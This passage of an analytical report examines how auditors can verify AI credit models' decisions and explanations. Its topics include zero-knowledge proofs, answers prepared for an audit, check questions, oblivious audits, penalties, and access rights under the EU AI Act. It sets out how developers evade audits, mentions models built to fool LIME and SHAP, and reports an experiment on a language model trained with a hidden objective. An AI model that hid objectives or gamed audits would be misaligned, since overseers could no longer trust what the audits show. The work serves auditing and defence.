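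This is fast, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the isolated area (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, the guarantee depends on the maker's signing keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use. These attacks are a concern in an audit because the lender may own the machine and have plenty of time to carry them out.

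*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, where the auditor wants evidence that relies only on cryptography and that others can check later. For a constant stream of decisions, it recommends proving only a sample. It recommends secure hardware where the parties are already willing to trust the hardware. None of these options changes what LIME measures, so a model that behaves innocently on artificial cases would also get a genuine signed statement from the chip.

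### How large a model can be

By late 2026, developers could prove single runs of very large models, but proofs of explanations and of full training covered much smaller ones:

| What the proof covers | Largest model | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A LIME explanation | about 700 weights | up to 1.5 minutes | Yadav and colleagues |
| One step of full training, which updates all the weights | 10.1 million weights | 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues, on a system called Kaizen |
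| Fairness | 47 million | 343 seconds | *FairZK* |
| One step of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed | 13 billion | up to 249 seconds | Xia and colleagues, on a system called VeriLoRA |
| A score on texts the auditor chooses | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

The last figure is a sum of separately timed operations on synthetic numbers, not the time for one complete proof. The method is still relevant because the developer commits to its model before the auditor picks the texts, as Luck and colleagues recommend. The score can also be a difference in performance between two groups.

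FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced in November, holds the record for proving ordinary answers from language models. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that it proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). On one high-end graphics processor, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second and keeps the weights hidden. By default, each proof checks only one token of output, which could be enough for a model that answers "approve" or "refuse".

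Solberg's system, Sable, proves that a whole reply was computed correctly. It took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights, and cost about 6 cents. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Xia and colleagues report that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens from a 13-billion-weight model. Sable is about 17 times faster per token, partly because it ran on newer hardware and didn't have to hide anything.

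Some claims about larger models describe a design rather than a finished proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a system meant for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, but reports times for only some of the system's components. A single matrix multiplication took 204,138 seconds, or more than two days.

Proving an answer with these systems still takes far longer than running the model. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same prompt. Like ExpProof, FlashProve and Sable prove the computations of a copy of the model that uses whole numbers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's copy picked a different next token from the 16-bit original in 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. A company that served the original model would therefore sometimes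 give honest answers that it couldn't prove.

Song proposes checking random parts of the original model's computation instead, allowing for rounding. This removes the need for a copy, but with the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

LIME would multiply the proving time of any of these systems, because it runs the model hundreds of times for each explanation. At FlashProve's speed, proving the 301 runs needed to explain one decision on a 1,024-token text would take about 46 minutes.

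## How can an auditor detect answers prepared for the audit?

In 2024 Japanese regulators searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads it runs, to see how well the company kept fraudulent ads off platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), first published in December 2025, draws on internal documents to describe Meta's response. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Staff wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

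Within a few months, the staff were finding fewer than 100 scam ads a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then built lists of the keywords that regulators in other countries were likely to use.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He said that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had halved in a year. The deletions removed real scams, but they also made the regulators' searches a poor measure of how many remained. Suppose 1,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' keywords find 100 of them. If Meta deletes those 100, the number of scam ads falls by 10 percent,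 but the regulators' searches find none.

Meta changed what users saw, but a lender under audit can alter its answers to the auditor without changing how it treats applicants.

### A few altered answers are enough

Suppose an auditor asks for the lender's decisions on 400 applicants, half of them women, and fails the model if the demographic parity gap exceeds some limit. Each woman the lender switches from refused to approved raises the women's approval rate by half a percentage point. If the true gap is one point over the limit, the lender can pass by altering two answers.

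Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove the general rule. The lender must alter at least

$$(|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$$

answers, where $d$ is the true gap in the audit set, $\varepsilon$ is the limit and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group. Hiding 10 points takes 20 altered answers if half of the 400 applicants are women, but only four if 40 of them are. An auditor should therefore include equal numbers from each group, even if one group is rare among real applicants.

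### Questions with known answers

The auditor can include check questions, to which it already knows the lender's true answer. For example, it could collect decision letters from real applicants and then ask the lender about the same people. If the lender's answer differs from the letter, the auditor has evidence of tampering. The chance that at least one check exposes the lender is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^{k},$$

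where $n$ is the number of questions, $m$ the number of altered answers and $k$ the number of checks. The remaining term, $q$, is the chance that the lender fails to recognise a check. A single check catches the lender if the lender doesn't recognise it and happens to alter its answer, which has probability $qm/n$. To escape, the lender has to get past all $k$ checks.

If the lender can't recognise any checks, an audit with 400 questions has these chances of detection:

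| Altered answers | 5 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 20 | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 40 | 41% | 88% | over 99% |

Checks are much more likely to catch a lender that alters many answers than one that alters only a few. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a lender that alters two answers, the auditor would need to check the answers to about 310 of its 400 questions. With that many true answers, the auditor could estimate the gap from them and would hardly need the lender's answers.

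The auditor can improve its chances by checking the answers that the lender has a reason to alter. Suppose the lender approves 120 of the 200 men and 90 of the 200 women, a gap of 15 percentage points, and wants to hide 10 of those points. In its answers to the auditor, it can approve 20 of the 110 women it refused, or refuse 20 of the 120 men it approved. Twenty checks spread over all 400 people catch the lender 64 percent of the time. Checking ten women with refusal letters and ten men with approval letters instead raises that to 87 percent if the lender alters only women's answers, and 84 percent if it alters only men's.

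The main weakness of these checks is that the developer may recognise them. A lender keeps records of its applicants, so it could look up every question and answer truthfully whenever it finds a match. If the lender recognises half of the checks, the chance of catching 40 altered answers with 20 checks drops from 88 to 64 percent. The auditor can make checks harder to recognise by changing details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as a name, but may not know which details the model ignores.

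A mismatch also doesn't prove deceit. The lender may have updated its model since it sent the letter, or a loan officer may have overruled the score. If 1 percent of answers differ for such reasons, an honest lender has an 18 percent chance of failing at least one of 20 checks. The auditor should ask about a mismatch before treating it as an offence.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Regulators usually announce audits, so a lender knows which questions come from the auditor. Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the lender answers a large pool of questions without learning which answers the auditor will use. The lender and the auditor first agree on the pool. The lender then runs its model on every question and cryptographically commits to the answers, so it can't change them later. Finally, the auditor picks some questions at random and retrieves only those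 answers.

The last step uses private information retrieval, a way of reading one entry in a database without revealing which one. Suppose the pool contains four answers (1, 0, 1 and 1) and the auditor wants the second. It sends the lender four encrypted numbers: 0, 1, 0 and 0. The lender can do arithmetic on these numbers without decrypting them, so it multiplies each one by the corresponding answer and adds the results. The total is an encrypted copy of the second answer, which only the auditor can decrypt. A request for any other answer would look the same to the lender.

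The lender must now alter answers across the whole pool. The main theorem gives a number of alterations that is enough to pass the audit with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\left(|d|-\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right)N_{\min}.$$

Here $d$ is the gap across the pool, and $N_{\min}$ and $n_{\min}$ are the sizes of the smaller group in the pool and in the audit set. The square root is a safety margin, which the lender needs because a random audit set can show a larger gap than the pool does.

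Suppose the pool has 2,000 people and the audit set has 400, with equal groups in both. If the lender knows the audit set, it can hide one percentage point of the gap between the groups by altering two answers, or 0.5 percent of the set. If it doesn't, it can hide the same amount and pass with 95 percent probability by altering 220 answers, or 11 percent of the pool. With 20 checks that the lender doesn't recognise, the larger share raises the chance of detection from about 10 to about 90 percent.

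This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the theorem gives a number of altered answers that is enough but doesn't prove that the lender needs that many. A lender that altered ten answers would bring the pool's gap down to the limit and pass about half the time. Ten out of 2,000 is also 0.5 percent, so the checks would catch it no more often than before. The oblivious audit makes detection more likely only if the lender wants to be nearly certain of passing, and whether it does depends on how much failing would hurt it.

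The safety margin in this example is 21 points, so the lender can't reach the required gap unless the limit is at least that high. Regulators would want a much lower limit, but that would require an audit set of more than 400 questions. With 400 questions and a limit of 5 points, if lenders approve about half of all applicants, chance alone would fail about a quarter of models that have no gap in the pool.

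Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to seven combinations of dataset and protected group, with an audit set half the size of the pool. The lender tried to hide half of its gap, and in the oblivious audit it aimed to pass 80 percent of the time. These four cases show the range of results with 50 checks, each with an 80 percent chance of going unrecognised:

| Data and groups | True gap (points) | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, oblivious audit | Detection, ordinary | Detection, oblivious |
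|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit-card default, gender | 2.8 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The detection rates come from the formula for check questions, not from simulated attacks. They roughly double in the harder cases, but mostly because of how the researchers set up the comparison. The researchers assumed that the lender would hide all of its gap wherever the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap. They say the margin was larger in some settings, but their figures imply that it was larger in all seven. The table therefore compares a lender that hides half of its gap in an ordinary audit with one that hides all of it in an oblivious audit.

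The retrieval itself is fast when the database is small. With a database of 128 KiB, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, one retrieval took 1.1 milliseconds and 8 KiB of data, so an auditor could collect 400 answers in under half a second. With an 8 GiB database, each retrieval took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude the preparation and running the model on the whole pool, which takes little computation for a credit model but could take a lot for a larger one.

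A simpler procedure might work almost as well. Once the lender has committed to each answer separately, the auditor could openly name the cases it has picked, and the lender could reveal only those answers. Keeping the choice secret is mainly useful if the auditor wants to reuse its questions.

Neither version stops a lender from using a fairer model for the whole pool than for its applicants. The pool must also resemble the people the lender serves, or passing the audit is little evidence of how the lender treats them. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could instead send encrypted cases directly to a committed model, without an agreed pool, but running a model on encrypted data is still slow and often requires changes to the model.

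### Comparing answers with what really happened

An auditor that has no check questions may still know the correct decisions. For example, it might have records showing which of 400 past borrowers repaid. A good model makes some mistakes on these people, but a lender that alters many answers will seem to make more. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an auditor can detect tampering by setting a limit on these mistakes.

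An auditor that checks a lender's answers against its own records provably can't detect prepared answers if the lender knows those records and the limit for passing. The lender can then search for a set of answers that is both fair enough and accurate enough to pass. Such a set must exist, because otherwise the auditor could have failed the lender without asking anything. The same holds for any other public standard for believable answers, so an auditor should not rely on a well-known public dataset.

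If the auditor's records are private, the lender's best plan is to start from its model's real answers and change as few as possible. The chance of detection then depends on how large the gap between men's and women's repayment rates in the records is, compared with the auditor's limit on errors. If men and women repaid equally often, the chance is zero, because fair answers look believable. The chance rises towards certainty as the gap approaches the limit.

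The exact formula assumes that an honest lender is equally likely to send any set of answers within the error limit. With hundreds of questions, nearly all such sets are close to the limit, so even small alterations tend to push the number of errors over it. A lender with a more accurate model can cheat without exceeding the limit. Suppose the auditor allows 80 errors in 400 answers and the lender's model makes 72. The lender alters 20 borderline answers, eight of which were already wrong. This corrects eight errors and adds 12, so the lender passes with 76.

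Garcia Bourrée and colleagues confirmed in experiments that such room exists. They trained models to predict employment from Minnesota census records and to recognise features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. With various manipulation methods, a developer could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, usually the whole gap. The researchers then set the error limit at the error rate of their best model and raised the number of questions from 100 to 5,000. This stopped a developer from hiding any of the gap only in the smile task, on which good models make few mistakes. In the other cases, a developer could still hide some of it even with 5,000 questions.

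All the manipulation methods were standard techniques for making models fairer. A lender that can prepare fair answers for an auditor could therefore use much the same software to make fairer decisions about applicants.

Auditing lenders is also difficult because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The auditor's records will mostly cover people who got loans, but a lender can hide discrimination against women by altering its answers about the people it refused. The auditor would need data from other lenders that accepted similar people.

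### Changing the model after the audit

A lender can also answer every question truthfully and switch to another model afterwards. If the lender has not made a cryptographic commitment to the original model, the auditor can only repeat the old questions and check whether the answers have changed. The lender will pass this check if the new model gives the same answers to those questions, even if it differs everywhere else.

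*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) defines an audit as manipulation-proof if its estimate of the gap stays within a chosen margin of the true gap for every model the lender could switch to without contradicting its earlier answers. A random sample doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an auditor asks about 100 women chosen at random from 200 and learns that the lender approves 45 of them. At the time, 45 percent is a good estimate of the approval rate for all 200. But a lender with a flexible model could later refuse the other 100, and the approval rate would fall to 22.5 percent.

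To rule this out, the auditor must know what kind of model the lender uses. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above some income, and that there are 1,000 applicants with different incomes. The auditor asks about the applicant with the middle income, then about the middle applicant in the half that contains the cutoff, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find the cutoff, which determines all 1,000 decisions. The lender can't then change any decision without contradicting an answer or using another kind of model.

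For more complicated models, Yan and Zhang describe a method that needs the fewest questions in the worst case, but prove that even approximating this number is computationally infeasible. Their practical method starts with a guess at the lender's model. Software then looks for two models that agree with the guess on the questions chosen so far but have very different gaps, and adds questions that would tell them apart. When it finds no more such pairs, it sends the questions to the lender. If the answers match the guess, the audit is finished. Otherwise, the software makes a new guess and repeats these steps.

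This works only if the type of model limits what the lender can do. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. With such a model, an auditor who had checked 10 percent of each group could still only place the gap between the groups within a range 1.8 wide, on a scale from −1 to 1. In tests on three datasets, models with more capacity to fit arbitrary answers left more room for manipulation, and simple linear models left little on the two larger datasets. This is another reason to require readable models, since the auditor then knows how far the lender can depart from the answers it gave.

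*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes a newer method in which each question contains one person from every protected group and the auditor never learns the individual predictions. This reduces the risk that an audit reveals the model, a risk that developers give as one of their main reasons for refusing access.

### How large a gap can open up

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a lender with a fully flexible model can change after the audit. Suppose a lender has 500 male and 500 female applicants and approves half of each, so there is no gap. It could create one in favour of men by approving the 250 men it refused and refusing the 250 women it approved. These are the 500 exploitable cases. If the auditor checks $B$ people in total and there are $N$ exploitable cases, the lender can increase the gap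 by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. With 400 questions, this is (500 − 400)/500, or 0.2. The lender passes with no gap and can then approve men 20 percentage points more often than women, without contradicting a single answer.

That result assumes the best possible auditor, which spends all 400 questions on exploitable cases. A real auditor doesn't know which cases are exploitable until it has the answers. If it picks 400 of the 1,000 applicants at random, about 200 will be exploitable, and the lender can use the other 300 exploitable cases to open a gap of 0.6.

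The best auditor's choice of audit set would also be a poor basis for certifying a model, because a set of refused men and approved women shows an enormous gap even in a model that has none. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor that must include equal numbers of men and women and estimate the original gap to within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lender in the example can create a gap of 0.58, so an auditor who must use a representative set does little better than one who samples at random.

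These figures assume a worst-case lender that can change any decision outside the audit set, for example by storing the audited answers in a list and using another model for everyone else. They also assume that the lender wants the largest possible gap. A lender that cares about profit would have little reason to refuse every creditworthy woman the auditor didn't ask about. In experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, the changes were well below the theoretical limits. With logistic regression on COMPAS, a little over 50 questions left the company very little room for manipulation.

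In one respect, the calculation overstates what the audit can achieve, because it covers only a fixed list of applicants. If the model is flexible enough, the old answers don't limit how the lender treats next year's applicants, who weren't on the list.

### Repeating the audit

Garcia Bourrée et al. and Verma et al. both suggest continuous or repeated audits to address this problem. If a lender uses a discriminatory model half the time and the auditor tests it at four random moments, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one test will reach that model. Each round should ask about new people, because a lender can keep giving the same answers to old questions.

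But repeating the audit doesn't help if the lender recognises the auditor and switches to the fair model each time. To avoid being recognised, the auditor would have to send its questions through the same channel as real applications, with believable details, and may need legal permission to submit applications from invented people.

An auditor can instead check the decisions that applicants actually receive. OATH, the system in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, does this with cryptography. It records a short code for each application and decision as the lender answers applicants. Later the lender proves that the gap across all the recorded decisions is below the limit, without showing them to the auditor. To alter an answer, the lender would have to alter a real decision, so it would have to treat applicants more equally to look fair. The lender could still leave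 decisions out or record a person's group wrongly, so the auditor needs some applicants to confirm their entries.

### Which of these tools work for explanations?

All of these methods test decisions. Explanations are different because the auditor rarely knows the true one. Check questions can still reveal whether a lender gives auditors and applicants different explanations. If the auditor has 20 letters giving reasons for refusal, and the lender changes its reasons for a tenth of the cases in the audit, the chance of detection is again 88 percent. For SHAP charts, this works only if the lender has fixed the settings in advance. If the lender gives everyone the same false explanation, check questions won't expose it, because the lender's answers will match the letters.

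The oblivious audit could store explanations as easily as decisions. A million explanations with 20 numbers each, at two bytes a number, would take up 40 MB, and one retrieval from a database three times as large took 28 milliseconds. The lender would have to commit to its explanations before knowing which ones the auditor would read. That would stop it from editing a few charts by hand, but software can produce a million innocent-looking explanations as easily as 400. Altering more decisions gives a check more chances to catch one, but if the explanations are false everywhere, the auditor has nothing to check them against.

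Hiding which answers the auditor will read also doesn't protect LIME and SHAP from models like those Slack and colleagues built. Those models react to the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate, whichever answers the auditor reads.

An auditor's private knowledge can even favour the lender. Auditors expect income and debt to matter in a credit decision, so a false chart that shows these as the main factors looks more believable than a true one that shows sex as a main factor. Outcome records don't correct this, because they show who repaid but not why the lender refused someone.

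Guarantees about a later model's decisions extend to its explanations only when the model is simple. If the answers to the auditor's questions determine the weights of a linear model, they also determine its SHAP values for any given reference data. With a flexible model, the lender can keep every audited decision the same and still change the explanation charts.

The tools work best for explanations that predict decisions. If the lender says it refuses everyone below a certain income and above a certain debt, the auditor can put such people into a hidden pool, use approval letters from similar applicants as checks, and ask again about new applicants next year. The auditor can test a targeted explanation the same way, by recalculating the coefficients from the scores it retrieves.

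## What access, penalties and auditor pay make honest explanation worthwhile?

A developer that cares only about money will cheat if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false account of its model is worth €10 million to a lender. In the earlier audit of 400 answers with 20 check questions, the lender had a 9.5 percent chance of getting caught if it altered two answers and an 88 percent chance if it altered 40. To deter it, the fine must exceed these amounts:

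| Chance of getting caught | If the lender keeps the gain | If it also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | €105 million | €95 million |
| 88% | €11.4 million | €1.4 million |

If detection is likely, withdrawing the model's approval is almost enough by itself. If detection is unlikely, it makes little difference.

The EU's AI Act sets much lower limits. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a company that gives national authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, so only a lender with a turnover of at least €10.5 billion could be fined €105 million. A lender with a turnover below €750 million risks at most €7.5 million. That fine wouldn't deter a lender that could keep the gain, even if it were certain to get caught,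 but it would deter one that would also lose the gain, provided the detection rate was above 57 percent. Because the rule covers replies to requests, a regulator should formally ask for the explanation rather than rely on what the lender volunteers.

Higher fines would also put honest lenders at risk. Suppose 1 percent of an honest lender's answers differ from its letters for innocent reasons. If a regulator made 20 checks and fined the lender €105 million for every mismatch, the lender would pay €21 million on average. To avoid this, the regulator would have to investigate each mismatch before imposing a fine. A lender also can't pay more than it owns, so improving detection is usually more practical than raising the fine.

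### Checking some claims instead of all

Audits cost money, so a regulator has to decide which explanations to check. The economist Robert Townsend analysed a similar problem, called "costly state verification", in 1979. A borrower knows how much a project earned, but the investor must pay to find out. In Townsend's basic solution, the investor checks every borrower who reports being unable to repay the agreed sum, and no others. The investor therefore pays to check only reports that would benefit the borrower if they were false. By the same logic, a regulator should check developers that report no discrimination and needn't check those that admit to it.

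Most developers will report no discrimination, so the regulator may want to check only a random share of them. If an audit exposes a false explanation with probability $q$, the gain is $G$ and the fine is $F$, the regulator must audit at least a share

$$m=\frac{G}{qF}$$

of these developers. With a gain of €10 million, a fine of €50 million and a detection rate of 88 percent, this is 23 percent. With a detection rate of 9.5 percent the formula gives more than 100 percent, so even auditing everyone would fail. Random audits are enough only if a certain audit would deter cheating and developers can't predict whom the regulator will pick.

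The regulator must also keep auditing when it finds no cheating. If the threat works and every developer is honest, each audit looks like a waste of money, but cutting audits gives developers a reason to cheat again.

### When a developer prefers an opaque model

Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, study a regulator that can't commit to a fixed number of audits. They also let the firm choose how explainable its model is. The firm minimises

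$$C(x)+\Psi(x,p)+(1-p)\,m\,\eta(x)\,F ,$$

where $x$ is how explainable the model is and $p$ is the chance that it complies with the law. $C$ is the cost of making the model more or less explainable than it naturally is. $\Psi$ is the cost of compliance work, which falls as the model becomes more explainable because the firm can find its own mistakes more easily. The last term is the expected fine: the chance of a violation, times the chance $m$ of an audit, times the chance $\eta$ that the audit finds the violation, times the fine $F$.

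Explainability therefore helps the firm comply but may also help the auditor catch it. Suppose the regulator audits half of all firms and the fine is €10 million. Reaching a compliance chance of $p$ costs €5 million × $p^2$ with an opaque model and half as much with a readable one. The firm then chooses as follows:

| Model | Chance that an audit finds a violation | Chance of compliance | Firm's expected cost |
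|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 80% | 80% | €2.4 million |
| Opaque, equally easy to audit | 80% | 40% | €3.2 million |
| Opaque, hard to audit | 20% | 10% | €0.95 million |

If auditors do equally well with the readable and opaque models, the firm would pay up to €0.8 million to make its model readable. If most audits fail because the model is opaque, the firm prefers the opaque model even when a readable one costs nothing to build, and it hardly tries to comply. Lambin and Raizonville prove that if auditors can't find any violation in the firm's ordinary model, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance, and the regulator doesn't audit.

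Stricter enforcement can push firms towards opacity. Lambin and Raizonville cite earlier work in which larger penalties and more frequent inspections encouraged concealment, while more thorough inspections encouraged openness. In the example, however, if the fine is above about €29 million, the firm does best to choose the readable model and comply fully, which costs it €2.5 million.

A regulator might require firms to disclose how explainable their models are before it decides whom to audit. It could then audit explainable models less often because their owners probably comply, and this would reward firms for building them. But it would also be tempted to audit these models more often because those audits are more likely to succeed, a temptation Lambin and Raizonville call "regulatory opportunism". They find that mandatory disclosure can reduce both explainability and compliance if fines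 are small and explainability helps auditors much more than it helps the firm.

The published version of *From Black Box to Glass Box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025) concludes that audits may lead to more black-box models. The 2022 version recommends minimum standards of explainability, or no audits at all, in such cases. Abandoning audits seems a poor remedy, since firms in the paper's model have no reason to comply without them. Minimum standards are more promising, and so is requiring firms to prove their innocence, which Lambin and Raizonville expect to strengthen the incentive for explainability considerably.

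They assume that firms can use complexity to avoid detection but can't fake explainability. A lender that can forge a SHAP chart can also look explainable, and so attract fewer audits, while remaining as hard to catch as before. A regulator should therefore treat firms more lightly for disclosing information only if it can verify what they disclose.

### Checking before or after the harm

The regulator also has to decide when to check. Gillis and colleagues, who favour checking models between training and use, illustrate this with a lender that chooses between a risky and a conservative lending rule. In three cases out of four, the lender's training data suggest that good times are coming, and they do come two-thirds of the time. In the fourth case the data show that bad times are certain. The lender always prefers the risky rule, while the regulator wants it only when the data are encouraging.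 With profits and benefits in arbitrary units and an inspection cost of $c$, the results are:

| Regulation | Lender's profit | Regulator's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Harsh penalty whenever loans go bad | 2.5 | 2 |
| Inspection of every model before use | 3.75 | $2.75-c$ |
| Inspection only after loans go bad | 3.75 | $2.75-c/4$ |

Under the harsh penalty, the lender always chooses the conservative rule, because even a sensible decision can turn out badly. An inspection shows whether the lender made a bad decision or was unlucky. Inspecting only after loans go bad cuts the cost by three-quarters, and it still deters the lender from ignoring a clear warning, because doing so would certainly lead to an inspection.

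A milder penalty, which only takes away the lender's profit when loans go bad, would work just as well here without any inspection. But Gillis and colleagues point out that it could fail if good times sometimes followed a bad forecast, because the lender might then gamble on good times coming.

Inspecting lenders after the fact works better for catching bad loans than false explanations. Defaults are easy to notice, but an applicant given a false reason for a refusal usually never finds out. The regulator would need another reason to inspect, such as a complaint, a large approval gap or two contradictory letters. It would also need the model and data as they were at the time of the decision, so the lender would have to keep them.

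### What different kinds of access reveal

The chance of catching a lender depends partly on what the auditor may see:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the lender can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Measure approval gaps and test stated rules on other people | Answers prepared for the audit, and a later change of model |
| Model file and code | Run any test in private and compare the file with a published commitment | Whether this model makes the real decisions |
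| Training data and records | Build realistic test cases, recalculate explanations and find discarded charts | Anything it deleted or never recorded |

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should be able to do more than query a model. They should also have access to its internals and to information about how the developer built and tested it. A 2025 experiment at Anthropic supports this argument. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams and one model are a small sample, and the experiment doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

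Internal access is most valuable for complicated models, because a few well-chosen queries can reveal everything about a simple linear one. But Bordt and colleagues argue that even with this access, an auditor can't confirm that an explanation of a complicated model is the right one.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view from Casper and colleagues. It treats the answers to an auditor's own queries as the only trustworthy evidence and ignores the company's disclosures about its system, since auditors can't independently verify them. This is too strict when an auditor can test the disclosures. For example, an auditor can compare a lender's training records with credit-bureau files and the letters that applicants received. But the paper is right about documents that nobody outside the company can check.

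Records are especially useful against cherry-picking. If a lender runs ten explanation methods and files only the most favorable chart, the model and its answers will show no trace of the other nine. Only the lender's logs or staff could reveal them. Requiring lenders to log every explanation run would help, although a lender could break the rule by running the software on an unmonitored laptop.

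### What European regulators may demand

The AI Act gives authorities fairly broad access to high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Article 74* requires providers to give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data that the authorities need for their work. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

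Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests based on the provider's data and documentation have failed to settle the matter. An authority that suspects the documentation is false must therefore start with material from the company it suspects. The article doesn't mention model weights.

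Article 74 also lets authorities remotely carry out unannounced inspections and obtain product samples under a cover identity, both powers from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. The sampling power arguably allows a supervisor to send a lender applications from invented people, which would make it much harder for the lender to recognise an audit.

*AI Act update*, a note from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Act's general provisions and penalties. But the requirements for credit models don't apply until 2 December 2027, so before then a supervisor would struggle to show that it needs source code to assess compliance with them.

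The Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models, the large models that companies adapt to many tasks. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office may evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks, or when the information it has requested is insufficient. The Commission may demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts. This power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

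The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows access to the model's weights, to the computers that run it and at every level open to the company's own employees. The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the questions and prepare for the next evaluation. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

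A credit supervisor has clear rights to data and documents but gets access to the code last, while the Commission can ask for almost everything at once. Lenders can mislead a supervisor more easily with documents than with a model file, so Article 74 favours dishonest lenders by putting documents before code.

### Secrecy and security

Developers can object that wider access would expose trade secrets to competitors, let attackers steal the model, reveal personal data in the training records and help applicants game the score. These risks depend mainly on who receives the information and how they hold it.

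In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, the data scientist Eli Talbert distinguishes openness towards regulators from openness towards the people a system evaluates. Talbert considers openness towards the people evaluated risky when they have strong incentives to game the system, can work out how its inputs affect decisions, and can raise their score without improving what it is meant to measure. Credit scoring meets all three conditions, and an industry already helps people raise their scores without becoming more creditworthy. This is a reason not to publish the whole formula, but it doesn't justify withholding it from an auditor. Applicants still need enough detail to contest a refusal, and Talbert accepts that limiting disclosure makes this harder.

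To protect trade secrets and personal data, Talbert suggests secure facilities like those of the US Census Bureau, where approved researchers work with confidential data that never leave the premises. Auditors could inspect a lender's model in a similar facility, but the regulator or another independent body should run it. Unlike the Census Bureau, the lender has a stake in the findings, and if it ran the facility, it could watch which tests the auditors performed.

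The European rules reduce the risk of leaks by requiring authorities to keep information confidential and outside experts to maintain security protocols. Some risk remains, and a regulator that stored dozens of companies' models would be an attractive target for thieves. The regulator could instead examine each model in a secure facility and keep only the results and a cryptographic commitment to the version it tested. If a developer still refuses to share its weights, zero-knowledge proofs can establish some facts about the model, but they can't replace a search through its training records.

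### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even full access achieves little if the auditor gains from a favourable report. In New York, employers hire and pay the firms that audit their recruitment software. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same arrangement for pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in a randomised trial with the state regulator.

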